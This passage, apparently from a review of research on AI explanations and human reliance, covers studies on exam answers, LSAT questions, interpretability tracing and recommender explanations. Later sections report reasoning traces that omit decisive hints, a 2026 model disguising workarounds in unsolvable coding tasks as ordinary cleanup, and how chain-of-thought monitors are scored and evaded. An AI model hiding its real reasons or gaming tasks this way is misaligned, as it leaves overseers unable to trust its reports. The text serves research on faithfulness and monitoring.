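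| Description, plus doubt when the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| Original message and the worker's board | 30% | 65% | 45% |

People who read the original messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped because they could compare it with the piece they had in mind. It made them less likely to accept wrong moves but no more likely to reject right ones, even though the worker sounded just as confident. People need to see where the worker's understanding differs from theirs, and they can't when the worker repeats their own words.

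Adding expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong moves further reduced how many wrong moves people accepted, although this effect was only just significant (p = .049). No real system could do this, since it would have to know which of its moves were wrong. Doubts that followed the model's own uncertainty were nearly useless, because about 69% of the moves they appeared on were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. People accepted 49% of the right moves that carried a misplaced doubt, compared with 87% when the same moves had only a description.

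In separate tests, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became more uncertain when an instruction was vague, but hardly at all when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, even though they made many more mistakes with these pieces. They often chose a look-alike almost as confidently as they would have chosen the right piece. They also seldom asked for clarification. When working from images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of the instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%.

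The participants only judged recordings, and their choices didn't affect the puzzle. People working on a puzzle themselves might ask more questions, though the human helpers in the recorded sessions rarely tried to clear up misunderstandings either.

### Explanations for people who plan nurses' shifts

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with nurses and shift planners, who knew the task well. The prototype forecast how many nurses a hospital ward would need and suggested changes to the shift plan, such as giving a nurse the day off when there were too many on the early shift. Each suggestion could come with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants tried several versions of the prototype and accepted or rejected its advice.

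Participants generally liked the explanations and found the advice more useful with them. But the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the advice or how confident they were in their decisions.

The explanations may have had so little effect on decisions because they repeated what was already common ground. The screen highlighted the days with too many or too few staff, so "reduction of overstaffing" probably added nothing an experienced planner didn't already know. The explanation was still faithful, since it named the problem that the change did most to reduce.

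The forecasts came with 95% prediction intervals, ranges meant to show how uncertain each forecast was. The planners in the study saw the same ranges as the people who had designed them but often misinterpreted them, and the uncertainty made the planners less confident in their decisions.

### Familiar reasons as evidence

When a system gives the reasons a user would have given, the user is likely to take that as a sign that the system works well. Whether that is a reliable sign depends on how often the system would also give familiar reasons when it is wrong.

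Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs and gets 80 right. Its saliency maps look familiar to the user for 60 of the 80 right answers and 5 of the 20 wrong ones. Answers with familiar maps are therefore right 92% of the time (60 of 65), compared with 57% for the others (20 of 35), so the user does well to trust the answers with familiar maps more. Now suppose the maps are replaced with sentences from a program trained to sound like a person, which gives a familiar reason for 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Answers with familiar reasons are right 80% of the time, the same as without any explanation. These explanations may make the user more confident, but they don't help her tell which answers to trust.

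Yang and colleagues' results show that familiarity can be useful evidence. Their maps, made from the classifier's responses to partly hidden images, helped people notice some of its mistakes. But the maps also made people slightly worse at recognising when the classifier was right. It sometimes reaches the correct answer using strange parts of a photograph, and a map of those parts makes the answer look wrong. This evidence also depends on the familiar reasons being the real ones, which is much harder to establish for a language model that describes its own reasoning.

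The user's own reasons also have to be good. Most people can easily recognise everyday objects such as toasters, so if a system's map resembles theirs, the system is probably using sensible parts of the image. People are much less reliable at judging who will repay a loan. If a bank's system and its loan officer both wrongly associate a certain postcode with unpaid debts, the officer will find the system's explanations convincing and won't notice the error. Two people who share a mistake have the same problem, but the officer may assume that the system reached its conclusion independently, when it could have learned the association from her colleagues' past decisions.

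A system that always agreed with its user would also be of little use. The robot with the cake was most helpful when it had information the user didn't. Its reason was unfamiliar, so she couldn't judge it by comparing it with her own, but she could check it by opening the door and feeling how cold the patio was.

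## Language-model explanations of exam answers and trust in wrong answers

Someone who asks a language model to solve a hard physics problem can rarely check the answer easily. She has to decide whether to believe it, usually with an explanation alongside. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people answers to judge, half of which were wrong, and compared five ways of presenting them.

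### One answer presented in five ways

The problems came from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and assigned 25 of them to each condition. Every participant judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a reasoning trace (intermediate text) before it answers. For each problem, participants first said whether they could solve it themselves, then saw the model's answer and said whether it was correct. They earned a fixed $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

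One problem is to evaluate the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The model chose the correct answer, π²/4 − 2, from four options.

| Condition | Who wrote the explanation | What it looked like for the integral |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Nobody | No explanation |
| Reasoning trace | DeepSeek R1, before answering | A long stretch of working, with second thoughts ("But wait") and repeated checks |
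| Summary of the trace | GPT-4o-mini | A few sentences naming the symmetry rule, the method and the result |
| Arguments for the answer | DeepSeek V3, after R1 had answered | A tidy derivation that ends at the chosen option |
| Arguments on both sides | DeepSeek V3, after R1 had answered | A similar derivation, then reasons why the answer might be wrong |

The model made no mistake in this example, so the reasons against its answer describe only possible mistakes, such as getting −1 for an integral that equals 1, which would lead to a different option. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell whether the model made that mistake.

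### The explanations people found most helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the arguments for the answer, 72% of the arguments on both sides, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the reasoning traces.

DeepSeek V3 received only the problem and R1's answer, with an instruction to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Any match between its explanation and how R1 reached the answer would therefore be a coincidence. R1's reasoning trace is at least text that R1 wrote before giving its answer, although researchers dispute how faithfully such text reports what produced the answer.

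The traces were also long and repetitive, so some participants who said no may have been unable to follow them. The ranking is fairly secure, since arguments on both sides differed reliably from the other three kinds of explanation (p ≤ .007).

### Accepting right and wrong answers

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Because half the answers were wrong, a participant who decided by coin toss which answers to accept, or who accepted all of them, would have a false trust of about 50%.

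| Condition | Answers judged correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.9% | 53.7% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 76.0% | 53.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 64.6% | 52.4% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 66.0% | 75.0% | 57.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

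The share of wrong answers accepted follows from the two columns before it. Half the answers were right, so the share judged correct is the average of the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers:

wrong answers accepted = 2 × answers judged correct − right answers accepted

For the arguments in favour, this gives 2 × 66.0 − 75.0 = 57.0. Palod and colleagues also report this rate directly, as 54%, 54%, 51%, 58% and 47% in the order of the table. Their figures differ from the calculated ones by up to about one percentage point because two of their tables give slightly different figures for how many right answers people accepted.

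Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", raising acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. They also write that both significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. In their table, however, the people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that these participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That is probably true, but the other groups knew just as little and had less false trust, so the explanations must have helped them, unless the difference is due to chance.

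The claim that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct fits the traces especially badly. Compared with the answer alone, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided arguments fit the claim better, raising acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 3 or 4. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Even if every judgement is treated as independent, the true effect of one-sided arguments on wrong answers could be anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18.

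People's answers about helpfulness support the claim better. Palod and colleagues report the percentages for accuracy and false trust separately for explanations that participants did and didn't find helpful, so we can work out how many right and wrong answers people accepted in each case.

| Explanation participants called helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
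| Reasoning trace | 89% (55 of 62) | 84% (43 of 51) |
| Summary of the trace | 83% (55 of 66) | 71% (44 of 62) |
| Arguments for the answer | 79% (66 of 84) | 60% (49 of 82) |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% (53 of 73) | 45% (30 of 66) |

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. When they didn't, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones, so they told the two apart much better. But participants judged each answer before they rated its trace, and someone who has just decided that an answer is right may well call the trace helpful for that reason. This makes it hard to tell whether people learned most from the traces they found unhelpful, as the results seem to suggest.

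### What the statistical tests compare

All the published tests compare arguments on both sides with one of the other conditions. None compares traces or one-sided arguments with the answer alone, so the claim that they increase false trust is untested.

Two of the 12 tests on accuracy and acceptance gave p-values below .05. People who read one-sided arguments accepted more wrong answers than people who read both sides (p = .017), and people who saw only the answer judged less accurately than people who read both sides (p = .032). Palod and colleagues report no correction for multiple comparisons. Correcting for only the four comparisons on each measure would raise these values to about .07 and .13. The accuracy result also depends on the method. In a simpler analysis, the advantage of two-sided arguments was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

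People who read two-sided arguments accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues describe this as the only condition that improved both, but summaries also did, by smaller margins. People who read traces judged answers as accurately as people who read both sides (60%). With 25 people in a group, the study can't establish which explanation was best, though any explanation was probably somewhat better than none.

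### Explaining every option

Explanations helped much more in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of them right and four wrong. The students chose their own answers and earned money for each correct one. One group saw only the model's answers. Each of the other three groups also saw either the model's explanations, explanations by human experts, or the probability the model gave to each option.

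| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Students' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and experts' explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the model's explanations rejected its wrong answers and chose the correct option more often than any other group, which is harder than just saying that the model is wrong. They also agreed most with its right answers, and they were the only group to score higher than the model's own 60%. But they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

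The gain in accuracy is large and statistically clear (p < .001 against each of the other groups). The gain in recovery (38 out of 80 against 22 out of 80) is less certain. All the wrong answers came from the same four questions, so one mistake that was unusually easy to spot could account for much of the gain. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, presumably because one set was copied by mistake, and they report no pairwise tests for recovery.

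These explanations may have worked so well because the prompt had ChatGPT-5 write a sentence or two on every option, describing the option and how it related to the argument. Students therefore had an explanation for each possible foil, to use the term from the robot experiments. They could compare the explanation of the model's choice with those of the other options, and switch if a rejected option sounded better.

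In a related experiment, the same team (Cohen and colleagues) gave 100 students visual puzzles in which they had to choose the pattern of shapes that completes a grid. The team prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain only the option it chose, in three or four lines. Students who read these explanations agreed with 84.2% of the right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group. Those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. The differences in recovery fell just short of significance (p = .055), and accuracy was about the same with every kind of support.

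Another 27 students did such puzzles in stages, seeing the AI's answer first and then a text or heatmap explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and after the explanation it was 48.8%. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

The two tasks differ in more than one-sidedness. They used different models, and Cohen and colleagues point out that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than they suit visual ones. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, so students could check each explanation against the text. They could check explanations against the shapes too, but they first had to translate the words back into shapes.

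### When people already know the answer

Explanations can only help people who don't already know the answer. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested GPT-4o's arguments on common-sense questions, where nearly everybody is an expert. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and its argument against was that many people share one.

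The researchers took 100 questions and selected a right and a wrong answer to each. People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading an argument for it, an argument against it, or both. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study. The table averages results across the two sets of questions.

| What people read | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
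|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Whatever arguments people read, they ended up seeing less difference between right and wrong answers. An argument for an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that Grice's rules of conversation explain this. People don't normally argue for something obvious, so a careful case that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio gives readers a reason to doubt it. Reading arguments on both sides lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.7 and left those of wrong answers almost unchanged.

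A lower rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since many people share a bedroom and the argument may have reminded raters of that. The ratings with and without arguments also came from different people at different times. But the arguments contained no new evidence about the person in the question, and the gap between right and wrong answers still narrowed on matters people could judge well on their own.

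The exam study shows a similar pattern. Participants who said they knew the answer judged most accurately when they saw no explanation (80%) and least accurately when they saw arguments on both sides (62%). Among those who said they couldn't solve the problem, accuracy was 47% with no explanation, 51% with one-sided arguments, and between 57% and 59% with traces, summaries or two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues write that two-sided arguments help unsure users most. That holds for participants who thought they might solve the problem with more time, but among those who couldn't solve it, traces led to slightly higher accuracy and slightly less false trust. These figures come from groups of 25 split three ways, and nobody has tested the differences, so only the broad pattern deserves much weight.

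Knowledge protects people from wrong AI answers only if they judge correctly what they know. In the staged puzzle experiment, students who gave their own answer the lowest confidence rating switched to a conflicting AI answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who gave it the highest. Cohen and colleagues note that the lower rate isn't evidence of good judgement, because keeping an answer is a mistake when the AI is right.

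### Something to check

A larger experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that explanations persuade people of wrong answers. Before that experiment, the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. The participants looked for sources and became suspicious when the model contradicted itself.

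The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions, with responses attributed to an invented model called Theta. They had prepared the responses with real systems so they could control whether the answer was right, whether it came with supporting details, and whether it linked to sources. Every participant saw all the combinations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

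Supporting details made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues claimed the same result for their own participants, and here it comes from a direct comparison with answers given without an explanation. Sources were more useful because they increased reliance on right answers, though less than details did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

A link lets people check an answer without relying on the model's own account, but only if they follow it. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely did. Details and sources each also made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which could have revealed the mistake when the answer was wrong.

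Participants relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was no explanation. People can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and these contradictions occurred naturally, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Readers get no such warning from an incorrect explanation that is consistent, and better-written explanations may contain fewer contradictions without being more correct.

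Systems can also state what an answer is based on. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), crowd workers compared two responses to a question and said which they trusted more. One response was based on relevant documents that covered the question well, and the other on a narrower set of documents or only on the model's memory. The workers then saw the same pair with added notes, for example that a response had no traceable origin, and could change their choice.

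Participants favoured the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw the notes and in 165 afterwards. Both before and after, some preferred the weaker response because it was clearer or more practical, and several ignored sources when the question was a matter of taste. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The notes also came close to telling them which response was better. So the experiment shows that people often act on a truthful warning, but a system can only give one if it has the information, and a language model that has made a mistake in an integral usually can't warn about it.

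### Length and expressions of doubt

When people can't check an answer, they may judge it by how the explanation is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o were correct. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions and trivia, and got between 50% and 63% of them right. People who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people even more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

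Palta and colleagues found that the number of words in an argument had almost no relation to how far it moved people's ratings. But their arguments may all have been about the same length. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write short, medium and long versions, which is a stronger test. The exam study suggests that length helps only up to a point, because people found the very long reasoning traces the least helpful explanations.

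Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which gives some indication of whether the answer is right, but readers don't usually see it. In the researchers' illustration, a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 46%, while someone reading its explanation estimates a 95% chance that the answer is right. When explanations opened with words expressing a level of certainty that matched the model's probability, people's estimates came closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

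Such doubts were nearly useless in Poelitz and colleagues' block puzzles, where models were often confident about the wrong piece. The two results are compatible, because stated doubts help only to the extent that the model's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the range of model confidence, so the wording could reflect large differences in confidence. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers very high probabilities, and students who saw the probabilities were no more accurate than students who saw only the answer.

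### What a case against the answer adds

Explanations can help people find mistakes only if those for wrong answers differ noticeably from those for right ones. For example, an explanation for a wrong answer might contain a contradiction or cite a source that doesn't support the claim. In the LSAT experiment, the difference may have been that another option made more sense than the one the model had chosen. Users' knowledge and opportunity to check matter because they determine which differences users can notice.

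In the two-sided arguments, DeepSeek V3 gave reasons against every answer, right or wrong, so the presence of objections didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Participants had to judge whether the objections were good, and most of them couldn't do the mathematics. Compared with one-sided arguments, two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points, but they also reduced acceptance of right answers by 7. Overall accuracy rose only from 58% to 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .46). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making people more sceptical in general.

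The value of more scepticism depends on how often the system is wrong. Palod and colleagues chose an accuracy of 50% because false trust hardly occurs when a model is nearly always right. If people behaved the same way with a model that answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, adding the case against each answer would lead them to reject about 5 more of the 50 wrong answers and about 70 more of the right ones. People would probably also learn to skip the objections, since nearly all would be unfounded, and would then miss the few that were justified.

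## Language models that describe their reasoning in familiar human terms

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model made by the company, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Many people learn this method at school, so the explanation is easy to follow and sounds right. But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the calculation inside the model and found that it had used a different method.

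### Two paths to 95

The individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the "replacement model", to imitate the language model's neurons with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something people can name, such as "a number that ends in 9". The researchers named the features by looking at the texts that activate them. They then used a technique from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to graph which features strengthened or weakened others as the language model produced its answer.

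For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main paths that run in parallel.

| Step | Path for the rough size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the second number | Add something near 57 | Add something that ends in 9 |
| Combine it with the first | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

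The paths then combine. The rough path is a little off at every step, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Neither path carries a 1 from the ones column, as the school method does. Instead, the tens digit comes from the estimate of the sum's size. The model's explanation is partly right, because it has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as many people have, and does use 6 + 9 to get the last digit. The researchers also checked that the same features were active when they asked the question in conversation, so the explanation and the graph describe the same calculation.

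The researchers tested in another setting whether the feature for adding 6 and 9 does what its name suggests. The feature is also active when the model reads a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and has to predict the year, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Like changing the postcode in the loan example, this tests the system itself.

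The method can still miss a lot. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, so each graph contains "error nodes" for whatever the features don't account for. The method also doesn't explain attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier words, because it copies the attention patterns from the original model and treats them as fixed. When the researchers traced how the model finds the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial step seemed to work through attention, which the method couldn't trace.

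Reading a graph also takes judgement, because the researchers prune it and group its features by hand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, reports that this takes a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

The researchers found two paths in the model that together give the right answer, and the model's explanation leaves one of them out. The explanation also includes carrying. The researchers found no evidence of that step, though their tracing can't rule out that it happens somewhere in the model.

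### Learning to calculate and learning to explain

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large number of texts, most of them written by people. If one text contains "36 + 59 = 95", training adjusts the model to make 95 a more likely continuation, and any internal method that produces 95 will do. If another text contains a pupil's explanation of the same sum, training makes the pupil's words about carrying more likely. This process never compares the explanation with the method the model uses.

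According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain by simulating explanations in its training data but learns to calculate by a separate route. On this account, the explanation sounds human because people wrote the examples. Later training in which people rate a model's answers probably wouldn't correct the mismatch, since a rater who knows only the school method would mark the answer about carrying as correct and clear.

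The *Frogger* agent's explanations similarly came from a separate network that had learned what players say and had no access to the agent's Q-values. The language model uses a single network to calculate and explain, so it could in principle learn to report its own calculation, but training on ordinary text does little to encourage this.

Explanations learned from people can still be true, because the method people describe may also be the one the model uses. Anthropic describes three cases in which a Claude model wrote out its working before it answered:

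- For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. The written working was faithful.
- For the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.
- When the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that led to the hinted result.

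A reader would see orderly working in all three.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

The remark about carrying came after the answer, so it can't have helped produce the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, and the model can draw on what it has already written, so the trace may be part of the calculation. Even so, it may not mention everything that mattered. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether traces do in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

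Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with a hint in the prompt. The six kinds of hint included a professor's supposed opinion, a visual pattern that marked the answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. If a model changed to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably caused the change. The researchers then checked the model's reasoning trace for an acknowledgement that the hint had influenced its answer.

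Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's traces were longer when they left the hint out, averaging about 2,060 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with about 1,440 when they mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Both models mentioned hints less often on the harder of the two question sets.

Chen and colleagues then trained a model further by rewarding correct answers on demanding tasks, to see whether it would rely more on its trace and so write a more faithful one. Mentions of hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on the easier questions and 20% on the harder ones. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than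 2% of the time.

These tests show that a trace can leave out a decisive influence and still look complete. Someone who reads a page of chemistry followed by the answer "C" will assume that the chemistry led to C. But the tests don't show that traces are equally unreliable for every task. A model can adopt a hint without writing anything down, whereas a long calculation may be impossible without written steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were less likely to need such steps. The tests also cover only influences that experimenters insert and can therefore look for.

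### Traces of a 2026 model

Both of those models are now old. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model's "monitorability" has decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can infer what a model did, and why, from what it wrote.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. Some resemble the hint experiments. The researchers change something in the task, and a second model, the monitor, must judge whether the change influenced the answer. In other tests, the monitor must identify the steps the model took to solve a problem, or judge whether the result has a certain property. The monitor sees either the trace alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything.

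The score, called g-mean², is the share of influenced answers the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other answers it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced answers and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.72. Multiplying the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by flagging every answer, since it would then score 0.

| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
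|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for longer traces |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |
| Actions and final answer only | Higher |

Most of the decline in the first row comes from Astra writing less. Its traces are shorter, sometimes nearly empty, and often omit the evidence the monitor needs. This differs from the hint experiments, where the traces that left out the hint were the longer ones. A model that needs fewer written steps leaves less to read, and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote no steps at all when it added 36 and 59.

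In two of the tests, Astra's traces were less informative than its predecessor's even when they were just as long. Changing the task shifted Astra's answers, but the trace contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". In coding tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as a way around the rule. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment. But a reader who knows programming would find Astra's description more reassuring, even though it is less informative about what happened.

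The third row is better news for ordinary users. In two tests, one on health questions and one on encoded science questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the inserted influence more often than its predecessor's did. The health test is one of the two in which Astra's traces hid the influence, so the trace and the answer can change in opposite directions. Some of the other gains in this row came from mistakes by the monitor. Traces are still worth reading, because monitors that could read them did much better overall than those that saw only actions and answers.

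These scores can't be compared with the 25% and 39% from 2025, because they measure what a monitor can infer, while the 2025 figures measure how often a trace mentions a hint. A less informative trace also doesn't mean that the model behaves worse. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the most worrying results about hidden reasoning come mainly from tests in which the model was instructed to evade its monitors.

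### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation that leaves things out could still be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The participants saw a yes-or-no question with the answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. They had to predict what the model would say, even if they thought it was wrong.

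One starting question was whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up question was whether you could if the Oscars were modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. In the second phase, participants also read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. According to the explanation, pins have specific dimensions and weights, Oscars are acting awards not meant as targets, and the game would probably damage them.

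This explanation is sensible, but it supports either prediction. GPT-4 should now say yes if its answer depended on the shape and weight, but still say no if it depended on the purpose of an Oscar or the risk of damage. A participant needed to know which of these reasons the answer depended on, and the explanation lists them all without indicating which.

With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, where 3 is "moderately confident" and 4 is "confident". Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

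| How the follow-up question was made | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "All" changed to "some", and similar | 82% | 84% |
| An "if" clause that changes the conditions | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so the overall gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Even treating every prediction as independent, the true effect could range from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their human results are too weak to establish that. The confidence result is much clearer, although the design may exaggerate it. Everyone saw the questions without explanations first, so some of the added confidence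 may come from practice or from seeing a question again. Measuring that share would have required a group that answered twice without explanations.

The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also decided the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give pupils free or cheap school lunches, and a participant used this to work out GPT-4's answer to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations also misled people. One participant read that being a mail carrier is less dangerous than some other jobs and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive without being diagnostic. For "if" questions like the one about the Oscars, the explanation often didn't address the changed condition.

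They also had two language models make the predictions, and reported much larger gains, averaging about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. But these models could decline to guess, and a refusal counted as a wrong answer. In one typical comparison, an explanation led the weaker model to guess on 91% of the questions instead of 57%, which raised its overall score from 48% to 81%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. The explanations mainly led it to guess more often. That may be a real benefit, since the extra guesses were mostly right, but the human participants had to guess every time, so they couldn't improve in this way.

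Yang and colleagues' saliency maps were more helpful to people predicting an image classifier's mistakes. GPT-4's explanations may have contained less information about how the model worked, or participants may have found it harder to tell which parts mattered.

### Film recommendations with invented reasons

The model in the prediction study explained its own answers, but developers also use language models to put another system's decisions into words. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, did this for a program that recommends films by following links in a database. The program might go from a user who watched *Interstellar* to the genre "drama" and then to *Dark Water*, and that path shows how it reached its recommendation.

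The researchers asked a language model to explain the recommendations, giving it different information each time. Then 216 people each read eight explanations of one kind and rated them from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as whether the explanation helped them understand why they saw the film.

| What the language model received, besides the film's title | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A note that the reader is a layperson, and the aim of making the system transparent | 3.63 |
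| The same, plus films the user had watched | 3.57 |
| A note that the reader is a layperson, plus films the user had watched | 3.49 |
| Films the user had watched | 3.49 |
| The path the program had followed | 3.12 |

The explanations in the top row could not be correct about the user's tastes or the program, because the language model had no information about either. It made up which films the user had seen or which genre they liked. Only the explanations in the bottom row were based on any information about how the program made its choice, and people liked those least.

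The half-point gap between the top and bottom rows may be due largely to length and detail, so the ranking doesn't show that people prefer false explanations. The path-based explanations were also the shortest, at about 28 words in a single sentence, and longer explanations generally got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.46). The top two rows make a better comparison because their prompts differed only in the viewing history. Giving the model real films to mention did not raise the ratings, which suggests that whether the reasons were true made little difference to readers.

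Readers also had little chance of noticing false explanations, because they were rating recommendations made for somebody else and didn't know whether that person loved thrillers. Wardatzky and colleagues accept that people might spot invented claims more easily in explanations of their own recommendations. But a user who has watched a few thrillers would probably still believe that a film was recommended for that reason, even if the program had linked it to them through an actor.

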